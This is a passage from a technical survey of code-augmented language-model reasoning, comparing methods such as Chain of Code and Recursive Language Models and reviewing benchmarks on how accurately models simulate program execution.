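A call can also start a longer piece of work. In *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), the model writes code in a REPL, a programming session that runs each statement, shows its output and keeps the variables for the next one. When the model calls a subtask by name, the software opens another session, where the model reads the inputs with `get_args()`, works through the subtask and returns a result with `answer()`. The subtask may have no code at first, like `is_fruit`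 in Chain of Code, but the software is built to handle such calls rather than treat them as errors.

### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses model calls to process texts too long for a model to read at once. The software stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The main model initially receives only basic information, such as the text's length, its first few words and how to access the rest. It then writes code that can cut the text into pieces, call a model on each one in a loop and store the replies. If the code prints a long result, the main model sees only the beginning. The run ends when the program sets the variable `Final`, whose value becomes the answer.

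One of their benchmarks, OOLONG, resembles the fruit question on a much larger scale. A program has to label almost every entry in a long text by meaning and then combine the labels into an answer. GPT-5 scored 44.0% when it read the text directly, 36.0% when it could run code on the text but not call a model, and 56.0% when the code could call the smaller GPT-5-mini. Without model calls, programs written by another model, Qwen3-Coder, guessed the labels from keywords, much as a hand-written `is_fruit` might rely on a list.

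Model calls do not help on every task. On questions about collections of program code, Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0% without them and 56.0% with them. On OOLONG, the ability to make calls was not enough by itself. An agent that could call a model from code, but had the whole text in its own context, scored 40.0% with GPT-5.

In a follow-up, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) attribute the benefit to keeping each call short and familiar, even if the whole task is long and unfamiliar. They trained a main model on OOLONG texts of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested it on texts eight times as long. The calls labelled individual entries with similarly high accuracy in training and testing. Chain of Code's calls, by contrast, grow longer as a program runs.

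Recursive Language Models can work through prompting alone, but training improves them. The follow-up trained a model, RLM-27B, on simpler, artificial tasks that imitated parts of the real ones. On a set of difficult tasks with long texts, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the same model without this training and used about half as many tokens.

### What changes when the call is explicit

An explicit call leaves more of the exact work to Python. If `score` in the line `total += score(review)` is a working function that calls a model, the model supplies only the score, and Python does the addition. In the adjective program, Python could look up each number in the table after the model named each adjective's type.

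The program also controls what input the model receives. The `is_fruit` function above sends only a short instruction and the word "pepper", without the original question, the running total or the model's earlier answers. This makes the call modular, meaning that its result depends only on the function's name and stated inputs. The programmer has to maintain this restriction, because a program could include the entire question in every call.

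Restricting the inputs can also remove information the model needs. If the question were which things a botanist would call fruits, `is_fruit("pepper")` would leave out the botanical context, so the function would need a second argument, such as `is_fruit("pepper", "botanical")`. In Chain of Code, the model could find that context in the question.

Bugs also remain visible. If a program looks up `objects["peach"]` when the entry is called "peaches", Python stops and reports the missing entry, so a programmer or a model can correct the code. The method of Li and colleagues would instead have the model supply a value.

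*Tree-of-Code* (Li, Ni and Dong, 2024) describes an agent whose programs can call a model through a tool named `llm-function`. If a program fails, the system generates new attempts with different prompts, settings or models. The models then vote on the results of the programs that ran successfully. On a benchmark of tasks that require tools, the agent scored 81.6%, compared with 74.4% for CodeAct, an agent that writes and runs code one step at a time. But CodeAct used only GPT-4, while Tree-of-Code combined several models. It is also unclear how much the calls to `llm-function` contributed, because the paper did not test the agent without them.

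Recursive Language Models can see errors and revise their code after each run, but Qwen3-Coder still made many syntax errors when used this way. Its score on OOLONG fell from 48.0% to 26.0% when the calls could also write code and make further calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the worse results from deeper nesting to syntax errors that led to failed outputs and spread to the nested calls.

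Explicit calls can also introduce bugs that raise no exception. In the `is_fruit` function above, a capitalized reply of "Yes" does not equal "yes", so the function returns `False` and the program leaves out a fruit. A safer version would raise an exception for any reply other than "yes" or "no".

Explicit calls are inconvenient mainly because someone has to provide the functions. In Chain of Code, the model can invent `get_country` while writing a program and leave it undefined. With explicit calls, a working `get_country` must exist, or the program must build its own request and send it through a general function such as `ask_model`. A program that makes calls in a loop can also become very expensive, and Zhang, Kraska and Khattab leave controlling these costs to future work.

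The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Who runs ordinary lines | Who runs semantic lines | What the model sees at each call | Program fixed per question or task | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Code | Python, or the model if a line fails | Model | Question, earlier lines, history of the program state and current line | Question | No |
| CoGEX with CoTACS | Model | Model | Instruction, whole program and input | Task | Yes |
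| Think-and-Execute | Model | Model | Whole pseudocode program and question | Task | No |
| Binder | SQL or Python | Model, through a function | A short question and the named column | Question | No |
| ViperGPT | Python | Image and language models, through functions | The image or text that the program passes | Question | No |
| Tree-of-Code | Python | Model, through a function | The prompt that the program passes | Question, with new programs after failures | No |
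| Recursive Language Models | Python | Model, through a function | The text that the program passes | Question, written in stages | No, but it helps |

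## Where the accuracy gains come from

Li and colleagues ran Chain of Code with text-davinci-003 on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. It averaged 84%, compared with 72% for chain of thought, 55% for direct answers and 68% for the average human rater. These scores are now mostly of historical interest because language models have improved a great deal since 2023. But Li and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed and published the results for every task. We can use those results to estimate how much of the 12-point gain over chain of thought came from lines run in Python and how much from lines the model simulated.

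### Removing one part at a time

The table gives the average scores with examples from the same task as the new question and with examples from other tasks.

| Method | Same task | Cross-task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55% | 50% |
| Chain of thought | 72% | 55% |
| Chain of Code, interleaved | 84% | 61% |
| Whole program in Python; if it fails, model simulates it with a state trace | 82% | 57% |
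| Whole program in Python; if it fails, model predicts only the answer | 80% | 60% |
| Python only | 48% | 35% |
| Model only, with a state trace | 63% | 49% |
| Model only, answer alone | 57% | 50% |

When only Python executed the code, a program that could not run counted as a wrong answer, and the average fell to 48%. Without Python, the model had to simulate every line. It averaged 63% when it wrote out the program state and 57% when it wrote only the answer.

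The method needed both Python and the model to reach 84%. When the model wrote a program and simulated it without Python, it averaged 63%, nine points below chain-of-thought reasoning in English, so the code format alone does not explain the gain.

The arithmetic task is an extreme case. A typical question asks for the value of ((-3 + 5 × 8 × -4) - (9 - 8 × -7)). Python got 100% right, chain of thought got 48%, and the model got 0% when it simulated the program with a state trace. This is probably because a program can put the whole expression on one line, which leaves the trace without any intermediate results, while a chain of thought can work through the brackets one at a time.

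Li and colleagues also tested Chain of Code on GSM8K. Chain of thought scored 63%. Chain of Code scored 71%, the same as Python alone, so the simulated lines did not improve accuracy on this benchmark.

### How much the examples helped

On 12 of the 23 tasks, every question uses the same program with different inputs. The examples in the prompt therefore contain the program for the new question, and the model only has to copy it and change the inputs.

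Cross-task examples remove this help, and every method did worse with them. Chain of Code's lead over chain of thought shrank from 12 points to 6. Li and colleagues also tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model tuned for code. With examples from the same task, it scored 78% with Chain of Code and 61% with chain of thought. With cross-task examples, it scored 47% with both.

The gap between Chain of Code and chain of thought was also smaller with a stronger model. With examples from the same task, GPT-4 scored 91% using Chain of Code, 88% using chain of thought and 69% answering directly. With examples from other tasks, it scored 84% using Chain of Code and 81% using chain of thought. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to GPT-4's already high scores, which left little room for improvement.

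GPT-4 was also tested without examples and told to write Python if that would help. It scored 82% when Python ran the code and returned the output or error message, 78% with chain of thought, and 75% when it simulated its own code. The three methods ranked in the same order with text-davinci-003.

### Where the 12 points came from

Li and colleagues label each task by whether Python can run its programs or the model has to. They do not divide up the gain, so the sums here are calculated from their per-task scores. Summed over all tasks, Chain of Code scores 266 points more than chain of thought, an average of 11.6 per task.

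| Tasks, as labelled by Li and colleagues | Number | Chain of thought | Chain of Code | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python runs the program, which is the same for every question | 5 | 61% | 100% | +196 |
| Python runs the program, which varies | 6 | 84% | 89% | +29 |
| The model has to run at least part of the program | 12 | 71% | 74% | +41 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain comes from five tasks: evaluating logical expressions, closing brackets in the right order, recognising shapes from drawing instructions, arithmetic, and sorting words. Python alone scored 99% or 100% on each, so PAL or Program of Thoughts could have made the same gains.

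The 12 tasks labelled as needing the model are a better test of simulated lines. Hyperbaton gained 34 points and Temporal Sequences gained 38, but the other ten tasks lost 31 points between them, leaving a net gain of 41. Seven of those ten did worse than with chain of thought. The largest loss was on Ruin Names, which asks whether a change to a name is humorous. Chain of Code scored 55% on it, chain of thought 70%, and direct answers 76%. Li and colleagues say code does not help on this task.

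Temporal Sequences, which asks when certain events could have happened, is also a doubtful case. Python alone scored 93% on it, so most of its programs must have run without the model. Python alone scored 0% on each of the 11 remaining tasks, where Chain of Code averaged 72.2% and chain of thought 71.9%. Simulating lines made it possible to handle these tasks with programs, but overall accuracy was barely higher than with chain of thought.

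Using Python alone on the 12 tasks where it scored above zero, and chain of thought on the other 11, would have averaged 82%, close to the full method. This rule depends on knowing in hindsight which tasks Python can handle. Even so, a fair test of interleaving would include a version that falls back on ordinary chain of thought when a program fails. Li and colleagues did not test such a version with text-davinci-003.

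Interleaving helped with some tasks that Python could mostly run, such as the questions about dates. On questions about coloured objects, it raised the score from 64% with Python alone to 78%. But chain of thought, in which the model reasons in English from the start, scored higher than interleaving on both tasks, with 84% on dates and 87% on coloured objects.

### Three tasks that behave differently

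The averages hide large differences between tasks. These three show when interleaving helps and when it does not:

| Task | Chain of thought | Interleaved | Python only | Simulated, with trace | Simulated, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbaton | 64% | 98% | 0% | 62% | 55% |
| Temporal Sequences | 60% | 98% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| Logical Deduction | 66% | 68% | 0% | 79% | 58% |

Hyperbaton, the adjective-order task, is the clearest case for interleaving. Its questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%, and chain of thought did only somewhat better. Python alone scored 0%, but alternating between Python and the model scored 98%.

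The interleaved version is more accurate because Python does the counting and comparing, and the model only has to turn the adjectives into numbers, which is easy for it. The program's table of adjective types cannot explain the gain, because the model had the same program when it simulated every line and scored only 62%.

On Temporal Sequences, accuracy hardly depends on what runs the program. The model scored 99% when it read the program and predicted only the final answer, without Python or a trace. The gain over chain of thought must therefore come mainly from writing the program, perhaps because this makes the model organize the times. The programs in CoGEX similarly helped with sums and coin flips, although no interpreter ran them. The effect is not general, since simulating a program with a trace beat chain of thought on only 7 of the 23 tasks.

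On Logical Deduction, however, interleaving scores 11 points below full simulation. In the example with the three books, the model does nearly all the reasoning in one simulated call, which leaves little useful work for Python. Li and colleagues do not explain why interleaving did worse. One possible reason is that a model simulating the whole program has every line in context, including the later lines that use the order, while in the interleaved version it has only the lines up to the current one.

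Scores on Logical Deduction also depend heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues asked three people to write their own example programs for four of the tasks. The average scores across the four tasks were close, at 77%, 76% and 73%, but those on Logical Deduction were 64%, 54% and 43%. A difference of 11 points on this task might therefore disappear with other examples. The gap on Hyperbaton is more than three times as large, though it too was measured with one set of examples.

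Hyperbaton is also the only one of the 12 tasks labelled as needing the model where interleaving does much better than full simulation. On the other 11, interleaving averaged 72% and simulation with a trace averaged 73%.

### Separating the code from the interpreter

In these experiments, the programs varied from task to task, and many contained calls that Python could not run. Tong and colleagues designed a cleaner test in which Python could in principle solve every problem. Their test separates two possible reasons why code helps. A program may be a better way to write down a solution, or the interpreter may be better than the model at carrying it out.

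They compared three routes from a question to an answer:

1. The model reasons in English, with code forbidden, and gives an answer.
2. The model writes a Python program, simulates it in words and gives an answer.
3. Python runs the program from the second route.

English reasoning and simulated code differ in how the model writes the solution, but the model carries it out in both. Simulated and executed code use the same program and differ only in what runs it.

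The test had 1,113 problems across 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, searching graphs and planning the shortest round trip. Each of six models attempted every problem three times, for a total of 20,034 comparisons. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral-8x22B and Codestral.

English reasoning scored 17.21%, simulated code 17.37% and executed code 48.84%. Simulated code scored 0.15 percentage points higher than English, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.30 to 0.61, so the data are consistent with no difference. Executed code scored 31.47 points higher than simulated code, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. Executed code was ahead for all six models. Simulated code did slightly better than English for four of them and slightly worse for the other two.

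Chain of Code's results show the same pattern, except that simulated code did worse than reasoning in English. The pattern also fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that a solver usually carries out a model's plan better than the model does.

#### Harder problems

Tong and colleagues could make many of their problems harder, for example by using longer numbers in arithmetic or larger tables in problems that build up an answer from smaller cases. As the problems got harder, accuracy fell much faster when the model did the computation than when Python did, so the gap widened.

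Executing code also had a very large advantage on a group of hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest round trip, scoring 69.7% against 16.8% for simulated code and 17.6% for English. Part of this advantage may come from the five scientific libraries available to Python, one of which, PuLP, is designed for optimisation. A program can pass a problem to such a library in a few lines, but a model simulating those lines has to find the solution itself.

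All three routes scored 0% on the same ten tasks, including some sorting problems that Python normally handles easily. The cause may be the required answer format or the scoring rather than the algorithms. These zeros lower all three averages but do not favour any route.

#### Why simulation loses

Tong and colleagues use a simple model of risk, meaning the probability of a wrong answer, to explain the gap between simulated and executed code. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the chance that the model simulates such a program wrongly, and let r be the chance that the model gives the right answer even though the program fails or returns a wrong one. Then:

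```
risk(simulated) - risk(executed) = P(C) × e - P(not C) × r
```

Simulation lowers accuracy when it produces a wrong answer from a correct program, and raises it when it produces a right answer from a faulty one. It can improve accuracy overall only if the second happens more often than the first.

The program was correct but the model's answer was wrong in 33.08% of cases, and the program was faulty but the answer was right in 1.61%, a gap of 31.47 points. Since 48.84% of the programs were correct, the models got the wrong answer for about two thirds of those and recovered from about 3% of the faulty ones. The 3% may overstate how often they recovered, because a model can ignore a faulty program and answer from the question.

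This model also applies to Chain of Code, but the balance of gains and losses can differ. Simulation is most harmful when it replaces an interpreter that would have been right, and most useful when the interpreter cannot finish. For example, Python alone always fails on a program that calls `is_fruit`, so simulating the call cannot lower accuracy and may raise it. Python alone scored 0% on 11 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks for this reason.

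In the three-route study, 70% of the failures among executed programs were wrong answers from programs that ran normally. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts.

#### Is anything lost by writing code?

Tong and colleagues also argue mathematically that code is no worse than English for writing down a solution. They assume that both contain the same core information and that English adds only irrelevant variation, such as different ways of phrasing a step. Under these assumptions, no linear model (one that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of its inputs) would make larger errors on average with code than with English. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, which already rule out English containing anything useful that code lacks.

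To test the idea more directly, the researchers translated programs into English and gave the translations to models along with the questions. The translations raised accuracy about as much as reasoning originally written in English did, and the difference was not significant. In a further test with Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the translations did somewhat worse than the original English in every setting. In one setting, accuracy was 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with a translation and 56.5% with the original English.

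Tong and colleagues accept that their theory may fail when a program leaves out information needed for the answer. This is a real possibility with semantic tasks, but every problem in their study has a single answer that a program can compute. The results show that a model is a poor substitute for Python on algorithms, but they do not measure how well it handles semantic lines, such as one that checks whether something is a fruit.

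#### Stronger models

The six models are also much weaker than current frontier models. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger models on a smaller set of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in English, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%. The gaps between simulated and executed code were 12.6 and 4.1 points, both much smaller than 31 points.

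These percentages are not directly comparable because each route was scored on a different number of answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, the English score covers 330 answers, but the executed-code score covers only 138. If every missing answer counted as wrong, Opus's scores would be about 50%, 33% and 31%, with English first. GPT-5.4 would still score highest with executed code, at 50%. The test suggests that simulation has improved, but not by how much, and it includes no frontier models from late 2026.

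### Newer models with code tools

Many current models are reasoning models, trained to write long reasoning before they answer, and they can use Python as a tool. The best comparison for Chain of Code today would therefore be a reasoning model that runs code for exact steps and makes semantic judgements in ordinary text. The recent studies described here test other ways of combining code with judgement but do not make that comparison, so it is unclear whether Chain of Code would keep its lead over chain of thought.

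*Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called CodeAdapt. A model works on a problem in up to ten turns, writing English, code or both, and Python returns the output of any code. The prompt contains two worked examples that the model itself produced on practice problems. The paper compares four ordinary models using CodeAdapt with related reasoning models that could not run code.

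CodeAdapt averaged 66.5% over eight tasks, compared with 61.9% for the reasoning models. The tasks ranged from fixing typos and writing sentences under strict rules to logic puzzles and competition maths. The reasoning models did much better on competition maths, scoring 71.8% against CodeAdapt's 48.8%.

Without the worked examples, access to Python lowered the average scores on all three language tasks. On reading comprehension, the average was 56.2% with chain of thought, 48.9% with Python but no examples, and 62.8% with Python and the examples. But one model that the researchers analysed in detail rarely used code on that task, so running code can explain little of the gain, at least for that model.

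Code did matter overall. Two of the models averaged 70.1% and 68.0% with CodeAdapt, but 50.1% and 53.5% when they reasoned only in English with examples selected in the same way. CodeAdapt also gave the models several turns and feedback, so the difference is not due to exact execution alone. The reasoning models had no Python, so the study does not show how they would have done with the same tools.

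Recursive Language Models come closer to a test of mixed tasks, because their programs can call a model for judgements and GPT-5, the main model in some of the OOLONG tests, is a reasoning model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also made OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version of that benchmark in which the answer depends on pairs of entries. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong entries in the answer. GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read the text directly, 43.9 when it could run code, and 58.0 when the code could also call a model. An agent that could call a model from code but had the whole text in its context scored 28.4.

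On OOLONG-Pairs, most of the gain came from code, and model calls added a smaller amount. On OOLONG, code without model calls did worse than reading the text directly, and accuracy rose above that baseline only when the calls were added. This fits the idea that code helps combine entries and model calls help judge them. But the texts are long, at about 131,000 tokens for OOLONG and 32,000 for OOLONG-Pairs, so some of the gain may come from splitting them up, which would help even if the task needed no exact computation. The tests are also small, with 50 tasks in one and 20 in the other.

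*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reproduced Recursive Language Models with other models and found mixed results on 20 OOLONG questions with texts of up to about 65,000 tokens. DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% to 42.1% with the method, but Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. The 0% is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. With the method, Kimi K2 sometimes returned lines of Python when the question asked for a number. The exact scores are uncertain with 20 questions and one run of each, but a drop of more than 26 points suggests a model that already handles the whole text well can lose accuracy when it has to work through code.

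## How accurately models predict the output of ordinary code

Most of the scores so far are for whole questions, so they reflect both the quality of the program and the accuracy of the simulation. Researchers can measure simulation accuracy more cleanly on ordinary code, because Python can run it and supply the right answer. In these tests of execution prediction, a model states what given code will output, or what intermediate values it will produce, without running it.

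### A test item, worked through

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, published 800 items of this kind. Each has a Python function of 3 to 13 lines, an input, and the output that the function returns for it. This function is invented, but similar in size:

```
def f(text, n):
    out = ""
    for i, ch in enumerate(text):
        if i % n == 0:
            out = ch + out
        else:
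            out = out + ch
    return out
```

The loop takes the letters of `text` one at a time and numbers them from 0. If a letter's number is divisible by `n`, the letter goes to the front of `out`. Otherwise it goes to the end. The model reads the function and has to predict the result of `f("plums", 2)`:

| `i` | `ch` | Where the letter goes | `out` after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | front | "p" |
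| 1 | l | end | "pl" |
| 2 | u | front | "upl" |
| 3 | m | end | "uplm" |
| 4 | s | front | "suplm" |

The correct answer is "suplm". Python checks whether the prediction equals the function's real output, so an answer like "supml" gets no credit, even if the model made only one mistake. The usual score, called pass@1, is the share of items a model gets right in one attempt. Some papers also give pass@5, which counts an item if any of five attempts is right. Pass@1 is more relevant to Chain of Code because it uses the first value the model supplies.

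CRUXEval also has an input-prediction task, in which the model is given the output and has to find any input that produces it. For the output "suplm", the model could answer `f("plums", 2)` or `f("suplm", 5)`. The second call puts only the first letter at the front, so the word is unchanged.

When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 with chain of thought did best, scoring 81% on predicting outputs and 75% on predicting inputs. Code Llama 34B, an open model for code, scored 46% and 50%. The programs were fairly easy. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains that Code Llama 34B wrote the functions and inputs, and that a filter then removed functions that needed complex arithmetic or a large number of steps. The choice of items alone adds noise of about 1.5%, so small differences between models mean little.

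CRUXEval no longer separates the best models. According to *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models score near the ceiling on the original items but much lower when the inputs change. That study therefore used 7,450 items that pair the original programs with altered inputs of the same type. The drop may mean that the models' training data included the original items, or that the altered inputs are harder.

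### Longer runs and intermediate values

*Codoku* (2026) lists several other benchmarks that test whether a model can work out what happens while a program runs. REval covers intermediate states, the lines that run and the path through the program, and CoRe covers which parts of a program depend on which others. For `f("plums", 2)`, a question about an intermediate state might be what `out` contains after the third letter.

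Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built a much harder test from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one library routine. The test has 400 cases with four questions each. Two ask for the program's final output, one for an input that gives a short run and one for an input that gives a longer run. The other two ask for the values of certain variables during the longer run, one partway through a loop and one just after it.

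In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones. In a shorter form with clearer names, its loop is:

```
for digit in digits:
    if digit == "1":
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    else:
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    total += ones
```

The short input is `00110`, which takes five passes and gives 9. The long input is `01` repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 passes and gives 251,502. For the question inside the loop, the model has to state that after 501 passes `total` is 63,250 and `ones` is 500. The original program holds the second value in two variables, so the model has to give three values. The answer is wrong if any of the three is wrong.

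The models had no tools and answered each question once. Three of the four models took the test twice, once with the provider's high reasoning setting and once with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5.6 Sol).

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
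| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | High | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning made the largest difference, raising overall accuracy by 33 to 55 percentage points, although providers' settings differ in how much computation they allow. A model simulating a line is therefore much more likely to get the new value right if it can reason first, as in Chain of Code, than if it must give the value at once.

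Models were less accurate on longer runs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues compared 2,397 pairs of answers, each pair from the same model about the same Python program, with one short input and one long input. With the long input, 528 answers changed from correct to wrong and 147 from wrong to correct, so accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. Run length may not be the only cause, because the long inputs could also lead to different branches, larger numbers and longer answers. The number of branches in a program had no consistent relation to the error rate. The questions about variables differ from the others in format as well as in content.

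The hardest programs were those that used the library routine, which solves a network flow problem. On 30 such cases, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and no other setting answered any correctly.

### Which lines run

A model that simulates a program also has to follow the right branches. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) tests this with DexBench, a benchmark of paired tasks. In the first task, the model lists exactly the lines that run for a given input. In the second, it changes the input so that the program reaches a particular branch that the original input did not reach.

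For the call `f("plums", 1)`, every letter's number is divisible by 1, so the `else` branch never runs. In the first task, the model must leave out the line in that branch. In the second, it could reach the branch by changing the 1 to a 2. Hasanov and colleagues argue that a model that understands the program should be able to do both tasks, and they count a pair as solved only if the model gets both right.

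Claude Sonnet 4 had the best overall results of the 13 models they tested. Its scores on programs from three older benchmarks, from the simplest to the most complex, were:

| Source of the programs | Pairs | Lines predicted | Branch reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | 298 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 100 | 83.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| PythonSaga | 47 | 59.6% | 91.5% | 55.3% |

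Other models far more often passed one task and failed the other. QwQ-32B reached the branch in 53.2% of the PythonSaga programs but did not list the lines correctly for any of them. A model may be able to reach a branch by understanding only the condition that leads to it, whereas the list of lines depends on the whole run. A single wrong line number also fails the item, and models often had most of the lines right.

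Some failures had little to do with execution, because the model misread the instructions, gave no answer or used the wrong format. In others, it confused similar Python functions, such as `split()` and `splitlines()`.

Working out every path a program could take is harder still. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, Feng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate KLEE, a tool that does this. The fine-tuned model found the path with the most conditions in only 4 of 20 small C programs.

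### How errors add up

If a model simulates each step of a program correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability p to the power of n:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A model that is 99% accurate per step gets through 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. It would almost never get through the 1,002 passes of the contest program without one. It would need an accuracy of about 99.97% per pass to have a 77% chance on that program by simulating every pass.

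The formula is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent, and some do no harm. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, tested models on programs without loops or branches, much like this one:

```
x = 5; y = 0; z = -6
y += z
x = z
x -= x
y = x
x -= z
```

At the end, `x` is 6 and `y` is 0. If a model gets the wrong value for `y` on the second line, the error disappears three lines later, when the program overwrites `y`. A wrong value for `x` on the third line disappears at once, because any number minus itself is 0. But a mistake on the line `x -= x` makes both final values wrong. The effect of a mistake depends on how many later values are computed from the wrong one.

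La Malfa and colleagues define a program's critical path as the lines that its result depends on. They gave models programs of 20 and 30 lines in which the critical path could be much shorter than the program. GPT-4 did well when the path was short but became less accurate as the path approached the length of the whole program, so it was probably skipping many of the lines outside the path.

Another test used programs made of up to nine separate loops, each of which contributed one value to the result. An error in one loop could not affect the values from the others. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, the two strongest models in the study, did not get worse as the number of loops grew.

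Nested loops are much harder, because a few extra lines can multiply the work. Three nested loops of ten passes each run the innermost code a thousand times. Accuracy fell most sharply once the programs had more than two levels of loops. The programs were designed to produce small results, so large numbers cannot explain the drop. GPT-4 did best on the deeply nested programs, but its answers showed that it was guessing the result from a pattern instead of working through the passes.

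In another test, the models received several versions of the same program in one prompt, along with a statement that all of them should return the same result. GPT-4 did no better with the extra versions, and GPT-3.5 did much worse.

### Familiar algorithms and altered ones

A model can also predict an output by recognising the program. In the same study, models had to simulate eight sorting algorithms on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. GPT-3.5 often got the right result for well-known algorithms such as insertion sort. With less common ones, it wrote plausible traces but failed even on short lists. The amount of computation an algorithm required had little effect on accuracy.

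GPT-3.5 was also accurate on the longest lists, although it wrote much less text for them than for shorter ones. It had stopped simulating the algorithm and wrote out the numbers in order, which La Malfa and colleagues call lazy execution. This works because every correct sorting algorithm gives the same result, but it is less reliable when a list contains repeated numbers, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to drop.

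To distinguish simulating an algorithm from recognizing it, the researchers made small changes to five familiar algorithms. The altered versions were as long as the originals and took as many steps, but gave different results. No function name revealed what the code did. One pair was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and the Padovan sequence, in which each number is the sum of the numbers two and three places before it. For n = 10, the usual definitions give 55 and 12, respectively. Another pair sorted numbers in ascending and descending order.

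GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B predicted the output of the original code accurately, but were much less accurate on the altered versions. A model that followed the code should have been about equally accurate on both.

The researchers then tried a prompt they named Chain of Simulation, which tells the model to:

1. simulate the program instruction by instruction
2. report the trace at the end of each iteration
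3. think step by step and give the output for the stated input

Forcing a model to simulate the program nearly always improved accuracy on the altered algorithms, though only slightly. It also helped GPT-4 with programs that had no loops, where most errors had come from answers that gave a final result without a trace. But it made GPT-4 less accurate on nested loops, where GPT-4 had been doing well by spotting patterns. Llama 3 70B instead improved slightly on nested loops and not at all on the simpler programs. Simulation helps when the pattern a model would otherwise rely on is misleading, but it can also replace a good guess with a long calculation that is prone to error.

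These weaknesses also appear when the problems are written in plain English. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, paired programs with equivalent plain-English problems. For example, they turned a program that adds and subtracts variables into a story about people exchanging goods. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and accuracy on the two versions mostly rose and fell together as the number of steps changed, though not for sorting. GPT-4o's mistakes in code included mishandling a variable set to zero and reusing a value the program had already replaced.

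The contest program with 1,002 passes shows why a correct output does not prove that a model simulated the steps. Since the input only repeats `01`, the amounts added to `total` follow a pattern. The odd-numbered passes add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, and every even-numbered pass adds 2. These sum to 250,500 and 1,002, for a total of 251,502. A model that notices the pattern can answer after simulating only the first few passes, and one that has seen the program and its output before may not need to calculate anything. Chen, Bucur and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot distinguish step-by-step simulation from the use of a formula or a familiar algorithm.

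### Mistakes by reasoning models

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, studied four models trained to reason at length before answering: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models that La Malfa and colleagues tested did not have this training. The test had 427 programs with 12 inputs each. Five inputs were typical, five were extreme cases such as empty strings or very large numbers, and two were invalid, so the program would raise an error.

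Accuracy in predicting the output of ordinary code ranged from 85% to 98%. OpenAI's model scored highest on typical inputs, at 98.1%. Models failed roughly twice as often on extreme inputs as on typical ones.

Researchers then read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and marked where it first departed from the real execution. For typical and extreme inputs together, the paper's counts put about 47% of the failures down to errors of calculation, including arithmetic, counting and converting numbers. Most failures began at simple statements such as assignments. Some examples from the paper:

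- Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, and the error carried over into later results.
- It also counted 96 items in a list that contained 50 copies of "a" and 50 of "b".
- Claude took `range(-11, 0, -1)` to run from -11 up to -1. The loop never runs, because it would have to count down from -11 to reach 0.
- In another case, Gemini followed the program correctly to the string "aaayyyaba" but gave its answer as "aaayyyaab".

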